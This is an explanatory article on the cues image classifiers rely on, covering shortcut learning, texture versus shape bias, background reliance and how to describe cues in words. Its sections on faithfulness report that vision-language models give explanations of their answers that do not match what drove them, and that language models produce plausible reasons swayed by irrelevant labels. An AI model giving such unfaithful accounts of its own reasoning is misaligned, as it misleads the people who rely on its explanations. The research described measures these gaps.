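# Texture, background and non-robust features: explaining image cues that have no word

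## Predictive cues, words for them, and rationalization

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cow" or "teapot". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their own rules from many pictures that people have labelled. These rules are often accurate, but they are also often strange. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of classifiers that depend on the grass around the cow, on the texture of an animal's skin more than its outline, and on fine patterns almost invisible to the human eye.

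A predictive cue is any pattern in the input that helps a model guess the label, whether or not people notice it. Some cues, such as the grass in a photo of a cow, are easy to talk about. Others have a name that tells a listener too little, or no name at all. Yet a person who asks why the model answered "cow" usually wants an explanation in words, even when the cue has no adequate name.

### How training selects cues

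ImageNet is the best-known collection of labelled pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became the standard benchmark, which consists of photographs from Flickr and other search engines that people labelled by hand with one of 1,000 categories. The 2012 edition held 1,431,167 annotated images. Each photograph has a single correct label, so a picture of a dog on a sofa counts as either a dog or a sofa. The far smaller CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

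A network starts as many numbers, called weights, with roughly random values. Given a picture, it computes a score for each label by multiplying and adding, starting from the pixels. A formula called the loss turns those scores into one number, which is large when the correct label scored badly. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of pictures many times. The labels are the only guidance during training, and nobody marks which part of a photograph labeled "cow" shows the cow. Afterwards, researchers measure accuracy on pictures that the network has not seen.

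Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the consequence into a formula. Take two classes and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, which could be how furry the picture is or something nobody could describe, and they rescale every feature to have average zero and the same spread. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. In its simplest form the loss is the average over the data of

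−y · (b + Σ w·f(x)).

If the two classes are equally common, the constant drops out and the loss simplifies to −Σ w·E[y·f(x)], where E is the average. Each feature therefore enters the loss only through E[y·f(x)], its correlation with the label. Whether the feature has a name doesn't affect this correlation. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

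Several cues may predict the label, so correlation alone does not determine which one a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: use shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or use position. The network used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when position no longer matched the label. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured it. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used position.

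Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. Ordinary testing cannot expose it, since the test pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures. Collecting more pictures does not get rid of shortcuts either, because cows do stand on grass and most new photographs of them will show it too.

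### Visible, nameable, measurable, used

A cue can have four properties that are easily confused. It is visible if a person looking at the picture can notice it. It is nameable if it has a verbal counterpart, a word or short phrase that lets a person pick out the same cue in new images, with an instrument if necessary. It is measurable if some procedure can compute how much of it a picture contains. The model uses it if changing it would change the model's output. In daily life as well as in machine learning, a cue can have any one of these properties without having another.

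Most people can recognize a friend's walk from across the street, but they lack the words to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Other cues are easy to name but cannot be seen. Geirhos and colleagues retell a laboratory story, which they heard by word of mouth, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, and it turned out that they were smelling the paint.

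A computer can measure a cue that people can't describe in words. A phone can recognize its owner's thumb from the ridges of the skin, but no phrase would let a person pick that thumb out of a hundred. People have a word for the cosiness of a café, but no instrument measures it. A cue can also have a name and a measurable value without being used. For example, turning an office thermostat that was never wired to the boiler has no effect, even though the thermostat is in plain view, has a name and shows a number.

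Looking at an image cannot establish which cues a model uses. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and this was informative because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others. A doctor would have pointed to a cloudy patch in the lung instead. Both cues can be visible, nameable and measurable, but the model used the token and had learned little about pneumonia.

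People miss some cues altogether, including non-robust features. These patterns predict the label on ordinary images, but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image can break their link to the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may fail to recognize them because human eyesight is too coarse or because human minds cannot grasp a pattern that spreads over the entire image. Turning up the contrast would help if the problem is eyesight, but not if a person sees the pattern clearly and has no concept for it.

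Ilyas and colleagues describe the same features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a brittle feature can still be comprehensible. Suppose the photographs of one class were on average one per cent brighter than the rest. This cue would be brittle, because a slight retouch would erase it. Nobody would spot it by eye, but people could still describe it as "slightly brighter".

### Faithful and plausible explanations

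Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "kingfisher", and somebody explains that it did so because of the bird's bright blue back and long beak. The bird does have both, and a field guide would mention them. But nearly all the kingfisher photographs in the training set came from one photographer, who stamps a small grey logo in the corner of every picture. If we repaint the bird brown and shorten its beak, the classifier still answers "kingfisher". If we erase the logo, it answers "sparrow". The explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would mention the logo, even though it would sound a little silly.

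This example uses definitions from research on language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) recasts faithfulness as getting the causes right, so a faithful explanation of a classifier's prediction correctly states what the prediction depended on. The repainting and erasing above are intervention tests, in which a researcher changes only the cue that the explanation names and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

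Asking people which explanations seem right cannot replace such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model, they would not need the explanation, so their judgement measures plausibility. Checking whether explanations help people do their work is no better. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately explains the model.

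A short description of a large network will always leave something out, and some input will reveal the omission. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, graded for a given model and task or for a neighbourhood of similar inputs. There is no settled way to do this grading. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between models or tasks.

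A plausible explanation may also be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that explanations the language model GPT-4o rated as more plausible also tended to score higher on a faithfulness measure, but cautions that the sample was small. Results are worse for vision-language models, which take images as well as text and can explain their own answers. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses an image generator to edit the visual detail that a model cites, verifies the edit, and then scores whether the model's new response is consistent with its earlier explanation. All the models tested, including strong commercial ones, showed substantial gaps in faithfulness.

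### Rationalization

A rationalization is an explanation that someone gives because it sounds sensible, and would give whether or not it named what drove the prediction. One can test for this by asking whether the person would have given the same explanation if the cue it names had played no part in the prediction.

A rationalization can be true. Imagine another kingfisher classifier, trained on pictures without a logo, that does rely on the blue back. An onlooker who sees only the photograph and the answer will write the same sentence about both classifiers. The sentence is true of this one, but it is still a rationalization, because the onlooker would have written it whatever the model had used. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use "rationalization bias" to mean the systematic production of plausible but unfaithful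 rationales. They asked language models to compare summaries of a document and give reasons. They kept the texts fixed but switched the labels that told the models what kind of system had written each summary, or added an official-looking badge that carried no information. Both the verdicts and the reasons shifted substantially towards the labels.

Training explanations to resemble what people would say can hide the cue a model used. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review whose writer enjoyed a history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. A model wrongly rates the review as negative because of the word "Iran"; replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the rating positive. People avoid giving a reason like that, so a component that has learned to imitate human reasons will highlight "disappointed" instead, and the error will look innocent.

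The test comes from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions from common ideas about what would be a sensible cause, which include a stocking's knit but not its place on a table. Their best evidence comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which participants read a job applicant's file, rated the applicant, and reported how far certain facts had swayed them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the same influences from bare descriptions. The guesses closely matched the reports, with correlations from .77 to .99. Both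 groups were right about what influenced ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but for likeability, the participants' reports correlated at −.31 with the real influences. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is no evidence of insight if an outsider can match it.

People do better than this in some settings. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. Participants chose between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had counted. Their reports correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices at .57 to .86 on average, and were more accurate than those of observers who had seen all the same choices and were offered a bonus for accuracy. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the stocking case on other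 grounds, arguing that it concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. Neither reply undermines the method of comparing people's reports with those of outside observers. Morris and colleagues used that method to reach their more favourable result, which suggests that it can be used to distinguish insight from guesswork.

Readers can rationalize as well. Sevastjanova and El-Assady warn in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that people fill the gaps in an incomplete explanation from their own understanding of the world. A reader who learns that a classifier relies on "texture" will assume a familiar meaning of the word, but the network may be responding to something else.

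An explainer is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, that researchers use to describe in words what another model or one of its parts responds to. Its only information about that model is the pictures and measurements that the researchers supply. If they supply only a photograph and the predicted label, the explainer is like the people who never saw the applicant's file, and a sensible explanation from it is weak evidence about the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues went further, arguing that methods that force explanations into a form people find meaningful hide features that standard models use, so explanations cannot be both meaningful and faithful unless researchers also change how they train the models. Whether they are right depends on whether a plain-language account of such cues can avoid rationalization, and on what a researcher should report when no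 human concept fits.

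## Texture in ImageNet classifiers, and whether "texture" is the right word

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet recognize objects mostly by surface pattern. For years before that, the usual account was that CNNs recognize objects by shape, combining edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into objects such as cars. Texture bias is the tendency to classify by surface pattern where that conflicts with an object's outline. "CNNs use texture" has since become perhaps the best-known plain-language account of a predictive cue, and there is good evidence for it, but researchers who tested similar networks in other ways have described the cues differently.

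### Cats with elephant skin

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both suggest "cat", so the network's answer doesn't show which of them mattered. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture suggest different labels. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. A program runs two pictures, such as a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, through a trained network. It saves the cat picture's activations at each position, which record roughly what is where. From the elephant picture, it saves only averages over the whole picture, which record what patterns occur together but not where. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its activations and averages match the saved ones.

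The result is a cat with wrinkled grey skin. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. Its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

Geirhos and colleagues combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures to make 1,280 images. The images covered 16 categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. A bottle has no obvious texture, so they used photographs of many bottles side by side as the texture. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.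 For two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, the figures were 42.9% and 17.2%.

These percentages ignore the many answers that matched neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a ResNet-50 on the same images. It gave the shape label for 11.7% of them and the texture label for 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither.

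Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a ResNet-50 could learn to use shape by repainting all of ImageNet, giving each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. Surface pattern then carried almost no information about the label, but most outlines survived. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape in 81% of its matching answers. It also did fairly well on ordinary photographs, with a top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the five best guesses) of 82.6%, against 92.9% for the standard network. The standard network scored only 16.4% on the repainted pictures. The same design can evidently learn either cue, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to make it learn shape.

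### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues looked for the part of ImageNet training that causes texture bias. They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn, using large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Networks trained to name the large letter did at least as well as networks trained to name the small ones.

Random cropping, a routine step in preparing the pictures, turned out to have a bigger influence. Training programs usually show the network random parts of each photograph to add variety. A crop may cover as little as 8% of the original, which is enough for a patch of fur but often not for the outline of a dog. When the crops came from the centre of the photograph instead, the shape share of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting the colours, blurring the pictures and adding noise also raised it.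 With all of these, larger crops and longer training, it reached 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which uses no labels and trains a network to match differently altered versions of the same photograph, gave a shape share of 37.0%. Ordinary training with labels gave 40.4% when Hermann and colleagues applied the same alterations.

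They also found shape information in networks that rarely classified images by shape. A simple classifier given only the activations near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50 could identify the shape category of a cue-conflict image 66% of the time, compared with about 6% by guessing. An explanation such as "the network ignores shape" would therefore be wrong about the network's intermediate computation, even though it fits most of its answers.

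### Removing one cue at a time

A cue-conflict image shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. In an ordinary photograph the cues agree, and the cue-conflict experiment doesn't measure how badly the network would do without one of them. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

They also had three complaints about the images. The "texture" that style transfer copies includes colour and pieces of contour, so a network that classifies by this "texture" may be using colour or contour. Style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers a larger area than the shape, and convolutional networks add up evidence from the whole picture. Finally, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

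A control experiment in the original study gives some support to the second complaint. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. The third complaint probably explains little of the human result, because people told explicitly to answer by texture still leaned towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues altered ordinary photographs so as to weaken one cue at a time:

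- For global shape, the outline of the whole object, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- For local shape, such as the contour of an ear, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely spares strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the picture to shades of grey.

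Twenty people took part in the human study. The test set had 800 photographs, 50 from each of the same 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of a given photograph, for a fifth of a second. Participants chose from written category names instead of icons and could also press a "not clear" button. The table shows the accuracy of people and some of the networks under each alteration, as a percentage of their own accuracy on the original photographs.

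| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

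A ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Better training reduced this dependence a lot in the second ResNet-50, but it doesn't do so in every network. EfficientNet, a fairly recent design, did even worse than the basic ResNet-50. CLIP, which learned from captioned photographs, came closest to people.

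The pattern also holds beyond the 16 categories. Shuffling did more harm than smoothing in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, and most people would describe these things by their surface.

### What patch shuffling removes

The case for "local shape" relies heavily on the 28% figure, which depends partly on how Burgert and colleagues scored the answers. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half of the probability. When they took the most probable category as the answer instead, the figure rose to 36%, but the ranking of the cues stayed the same.

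A more serious question is whether shuffling tiles removes only local shape. It also creates seams, which are sharp straight edges that the original photograph didn't have. Burgert and colleagues tested for this by laying the seams of a shuffled picture over the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on pictures with seams alone and 0.07 on fully shuffled ones. So seams don't explain the whole loss, but they do a lot of damage. (They also interrupt some contours, so part of that damage may be due to shape after all.)

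To check that shuffling leaves texture intact, they compared the amount of fine detail before and after, and shuffled pictures got a perfect score of 1. But the formula caps the score at 1, so a picture that gained detail from its seams would get the same score as one whose texture had not changed.

Tile size also matters. A network that detects patterns 33 pixels wide, regardless of their arrangement, could lose much of its accuracy under a 6 by 6 shuffle even if people would call every pattern it used a texture. The shuffle cuts the image into 37-pixel tiles, and a 33-pixel window fits inside a single tile at only 25 of every 1,369 positions, or about 2%. At all the others, it covers parts of different tiles.

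Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shuffling can also mix pieces of the object with pieces of the background. Their main objection is that shuffling and smoothing may not be equally strong alterations. If shuffling destroys more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog, accuracy will fall further under shuffling, whichever cue the network prefers.

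They therefore put both kinds of alteration on one scale. They describe every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and compute J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by an alteration is then

1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures),

which is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when texture was the target than when shape was. By this test the word is "texture" again.

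Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, though, so their result doesn't straightforwardly correct the earlier one. They warped the picture smoothly instead of shuffling it, and they used an ordinary blur instead of the bilateral filter. An ordinary blur softens contours along with texture. In their measurements, one typical setting reduced the agreement between the original and altered brightness gradients, a measure of shape, from 1 to 0.57, so some of the loss they ascribe to texture may be a loss of shape. They limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and pictures they used.

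In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so people often disagreed about what the texture was. Their replacement test uses ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as brain coral. It presents each cue in a separate picture and records how high the right label ranks among all the network's labels. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with the 0.77 that Kim and colleagues measured on the cue-conflict images.

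"CNNs use texture" describes a cue in plain language, but other tests of CNNs have led to the descriptions "local shape", "texture" again, and "both about equally". Some of the disagreement is about what "texture" and "shape" mean. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, even if it contains small shapes. Burgert and colleagues use "texture" only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of an object's parts as shape. In a photograph of a hundred bottles, the neck of one bottle is part of a texture by the first definition and a local shape by the second, so a network's reliance on bottle necks would fit both papers' findings.

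"Texture" is still not a rationalization, because Geirhos and colleagues ran an experiment that could have given the opposite result, and what they found contradicted what most people in the field would have said. But the word was too coarse for their finding, and readers supplied a meaning of their own.

### Texture as statistics and texture as a word

Even if "texture" is the right word, a listener learns very little from it, because what a network responds to is closer to a long table of averages than to any dictionary definition.

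The averages that style transfer copies form a Gram matrix. Take one layer of a network, and let Fᵢ(p) be the response of its filter i at position p. The entry for filters i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = average over all positions p of Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p).

If one filter responds to thin diagonal lines and another to brown, the entry for that pair is large when brown diagonal lines are common in the picture. It stays the same if those lines move, because the average discards position. A layer with 512 filters has 131,328 different entries.

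This table is enough to classify most photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Leon Gatys and others in which a simple classifier given only Gram matrices did almost as well as the full network. In another experiment, researchers scrambled photographs in a way that broke up the objects but kept these statistics roughly the same. VGG-16's accuracy dropped only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize.

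The idea of describing texture statistically predates deep learning. In 2000, Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli described a texture with several hundred statistics, mostly averages and correlations of the outputs of filters tuned to lines of different widths and directions. A computer can use those numbers to generate a new patch that looks much like the original.

English has words for surfaces, such as "furry", "striped", "woven", "speckled" and "cracked", and they work well for a zebra. But "cracked" fits dried mud, old paint and elephant skin alike, and "furry" doesn't distinguish the many dog breeds in ImageNet, some of which have similar shapes and differ mainly in their coats. "The texture of a Norfolk terrier" helps only somebody who already knows the breed, because it repeats the label. A breeder has terms for the length, stiffness and curl of a coat, but even a breeder's vocabulary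 is much smaller than the table, and the network may not divide up coats in the same way.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as texture. Hermann and colleagues deliberately included dog fur, small letters repeated across a picture, and noise or fog over a whole photograph. Some of these are easier to put into words than others, and a reader told only that a model "uses texture" can't tell which kind is meant.

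### Evidence without a name

Researchers can show exactly what evidence a network used without naming it. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets for this purpose in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet computes a score for every label in each small square window of a photograph, then chooses the label with the highest average score. It does not relate one window to another, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

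A BagNet using windows 33 pixels wide on photographs 224 pixels wide reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%. With 17-pixel windows, it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Most ImageNet photographs can therefore be classified without information about how an object's parts fit together.

The final score is a plain average of the window scores, so a map of those scores shows exactly how much each part of the photograph contributed. To describe that evidence in words, a person still has to look at the highest-scoring patches and caption them.

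Some of the cues that BagNets use are easy to describe in words. Brendel and Bethge found that the networks often recognized a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. The networks recognized grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck, and book jackets by their lettering, so they mistook T-shirts and websites for books.

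"Fingers" is a good guess, but still a guess. A patch with fingers in it also has a certain skin colour, several parallel edges and a blur of green, and its score doesn't show how much each of these contributed. An intervention test, such as putting gloves on the angler or turning the water blue, could separate them. The captions also cover only the highest-scoring patches. Brendel and Bethge suspect that networks like these base their decisions on many weak local regularities, and most of the patches that add a little to a total will never get a caption.

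The map is exact only for the BagNet itself. To test how well it applies to ResNet-50, Brendel and Bethge blanked out the 100 small squares that the 33-pixel BagNet rated most important and gave the pictures to ResNet-50. The network's average probability for the leading label fell to 0.29. Blanking out squares chosen by four established methods with access to ResNet-50's internals left that probability at 0.38 or higher. BagNets thus find much of what ResNet-50 uses. But ResNet-50 also combines information from distant parts of the picture, which an average over separate windows cannot represent.

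### Vision-language models and the word "texture"

Vision-language models can take the word "texture" as an instruction. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models from 2023 and 2024 on the original cue-conflict images. When the models had to pick a category from a list, their shape share averaged 61.6%, far above ResNet-50's 22% and far below the human 96%.

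Most of these models consist of an image encoder, often a version of CLIP, and a language model that receives the encoder's output. Gavrikov and colleagues found signs that the encoder passes on both shape and texture cues and that the language model then selects one. In the few models where they could inspect the probabilities, a single option received nearly all of the probability. In one of these, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture labels were the two most probable options in only 17.7% of cases. A reader could not tell from the answer "elephant" alone that the outline of a cat had also reached the language model.

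Changing the prompt shifted the balance between shape and texture. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape share as low as 49% and as high as 72% with little effect on accuracy, partly by letting another language model search for effective prompts. They ran this search on the test images to show that such prompts exist. Most models moved further towards texture than towards shape. People also respond to such instructions. In the original experiments, the human shape share fell from 96% to roughly 70% when participants had to go by texture.

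Learning from captions may make a model favour shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to an image encoder's training shifted it markedly towards shape on conflict images. Captions can't be the only cause, because Kim and colleagues found a shape preference both in OpenCLIP, which learned from captions, and in DINOv2, which learned from images alone. However, two of their three OpenCLIP models had shown no clear preference on the cue-conflict images, so the preference measured in newer models also depends on the test.

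Cues other than shape and texture can also clash within a picture. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop task from psychology, in which the name of one colour is printed in another. The models consistently favoured the written word over the ink colour.

In the steering experiments, the word "texture" moves the models' answers in the expected direction, which shows that it is connected to something in them. To test how firm the connection is, Gavrikov and colleagues replaced "shape" and "texture" in the prompts with synonyms from a thesaurus. The synonyms for "texture" had less consistent effects than those for "shape", probably because "texture" has several meanings: the thesaurus offered "feeling", "touch" and "taste".

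## Image backgrounds: a cue with an easy name

"Background" seems an easier word than "texture". People rarely disagree about which part of a photograph is the cow and which is the field, and a computer can separate the two. Background reliance means using the scene around an object as evidence of what the object is. Researchers have tested for it many times by changing the scene and leaving the object alone, and "the model uses the background" is now among the best-supported plain-language claims about image classifiers. But "background" only refers to a region of the picture, so a listener still doesn't know what in that region matters, or how much replacing a field with a beach would change the model's answer.

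### Cutting objects out of ImageNet

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. This dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class. The researchers used a standard program called GrabCut to outline the objects so that they could recombine objects and backgrounds.

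In the test set called Mixed-Same, each object stands on a background from another picture of its own class, so a dog might get another dog's lawn. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class and carries no information about the label. The background gap compares the two:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Objects in both sets have rough edges and sometimes traces of their original background, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely cancels the effects of cutting and pasting. These effects can be large. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. The background gap is therefore 6 points, whereas comparing the originals with Mixed-Rand would have put the effect of a fitting background at about 20.

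The networks in this study date from 2020 or earlier. Those trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points, compared with 13 to 22 for those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training with finer labels narrowed the gap slightly, and training on more pictures hardly changed it.

They also removed the objects, for example by filling each object's place with copies of a strip of the surrounding scenery. Networks trained on such pictures classified roughly 40 to 50% of them correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy did not come from the scenery. A network trained on objects against plain black, with no scenery to learn from, still scored about 23% on the pictures without objects, probably because the edited region showed the object's size.

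A network can be fooled far more often if somebody chooses the background to fool it. In the worst case, where they could pick the most harmful of many backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues found one that made the network answer with the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. The effect varied greatly between backgrounds of the same class. The most effective insect background made the network label 52% of the other objects "insect", while most insect backgrounds rarely did so. Knowing only that a background came from an insect picture is therefore not enough to tell how strongly it will affect the network.

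A network may be able to use background cues that people can't. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the objects in ImageNet photographs and merged the labels into 127 classes. AlexNet, trained on such pictures, identified the missing object 41.65% of the time. Volunteers who knew the classes managed 18.36%, although they took about two minutes per picture. The comparison favours the network, which was trained on 289,031 blacked-out pictures and could also use the objects' sizes, since the black rectangles revealed them. Even so, "background" evidently covers cues that people don't pick up without practice.

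### Pasting objects at graded distances

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) go beyond fitting and random backgrounds. They built ImageNet-OOC1k, a collection of 1,137 ImageNet scenes with the main object erased, together with 12,321 cut-out objects. For the main experiment, they pasted objects onto 260 of the scenes to make 953,862 composite pictures and ran 35 models on them.

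Their measure of mismatch comes from the classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, which it combines with the picture's activations to score that class. Two classes with similar lists draw on similar evidence. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists for classes i and j, their distance is

D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖).

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. They define the distance between an object and a background as the distance between the object's class and the class of the object originally in that background. For example, other birds are close to a background that originally contained a hen.

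With the object erased and nothing pasted in, six representative models still picked the right label out of 1,000 for 13.3% of the scenes on average. Guessing would give 0.1%. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, compared with about 3% by chance.

With objects pasted in, average accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. Individual models lost between 9 and 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. CLIP showed the same decline, so learning from captions does not remove a model's dependence on the scene. Pasting artefacts explain little of the decline. After adjusting for the position and size of the objects, and for the general difficulty of each background and each cut-out, the average fall was still 9.9 points, compared with 14.5 before.

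### Which distance predicts the damage

A natural reading of this result is that a background does more harm the less it has to do with the object. If so, a person could predict the harm from the meanings of the two words. Bersch and colleagues tested this by keeping the pictures and the models' answers fixed and sorting the pictures by other kinds of distance. One was the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Another was based on CLIP's text encoder, which turned each class name into a list of numbers. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each of three networks that had learned from images without labels (DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE).

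| Distance between classes | Average accuracy as distance grows |
| --- | --- |
| Weights of ten classifiers | Falls steadily, by 14.5 points |
| Weights of the three probes, averaged | Falls, by 12.0 points |
| Similarity of example photographs, from DINOv2 | Falls, then rises to about 2 points above its start |
| CLIP's text numbers for the class names | Falls, then rises above its start |
| Steps in WordNet | Falls, then rises |

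The word-based distances therefore do not predict how much a background matters, at least for the average model. A background that is very distant in WordNet can reduce accuracy less than a moderately distant one. CLIP is a partial exception. Its accuracy declined overall as its own text distance increased, but with increasing WordNet distance it fell and then rose, as it did for the other models.

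Similarity between photographs also failed, even though it came from the same DINOv2 activations as one of the successful probes, so the problem is not simply that words are worse than pictures. The distances that worked all came from systems trained to tell the ImageNet classes apart. Such training picks out the differences that separate one label from another, and two classes can differ in these ways even if they look alike overall or mean nearly the same thing.

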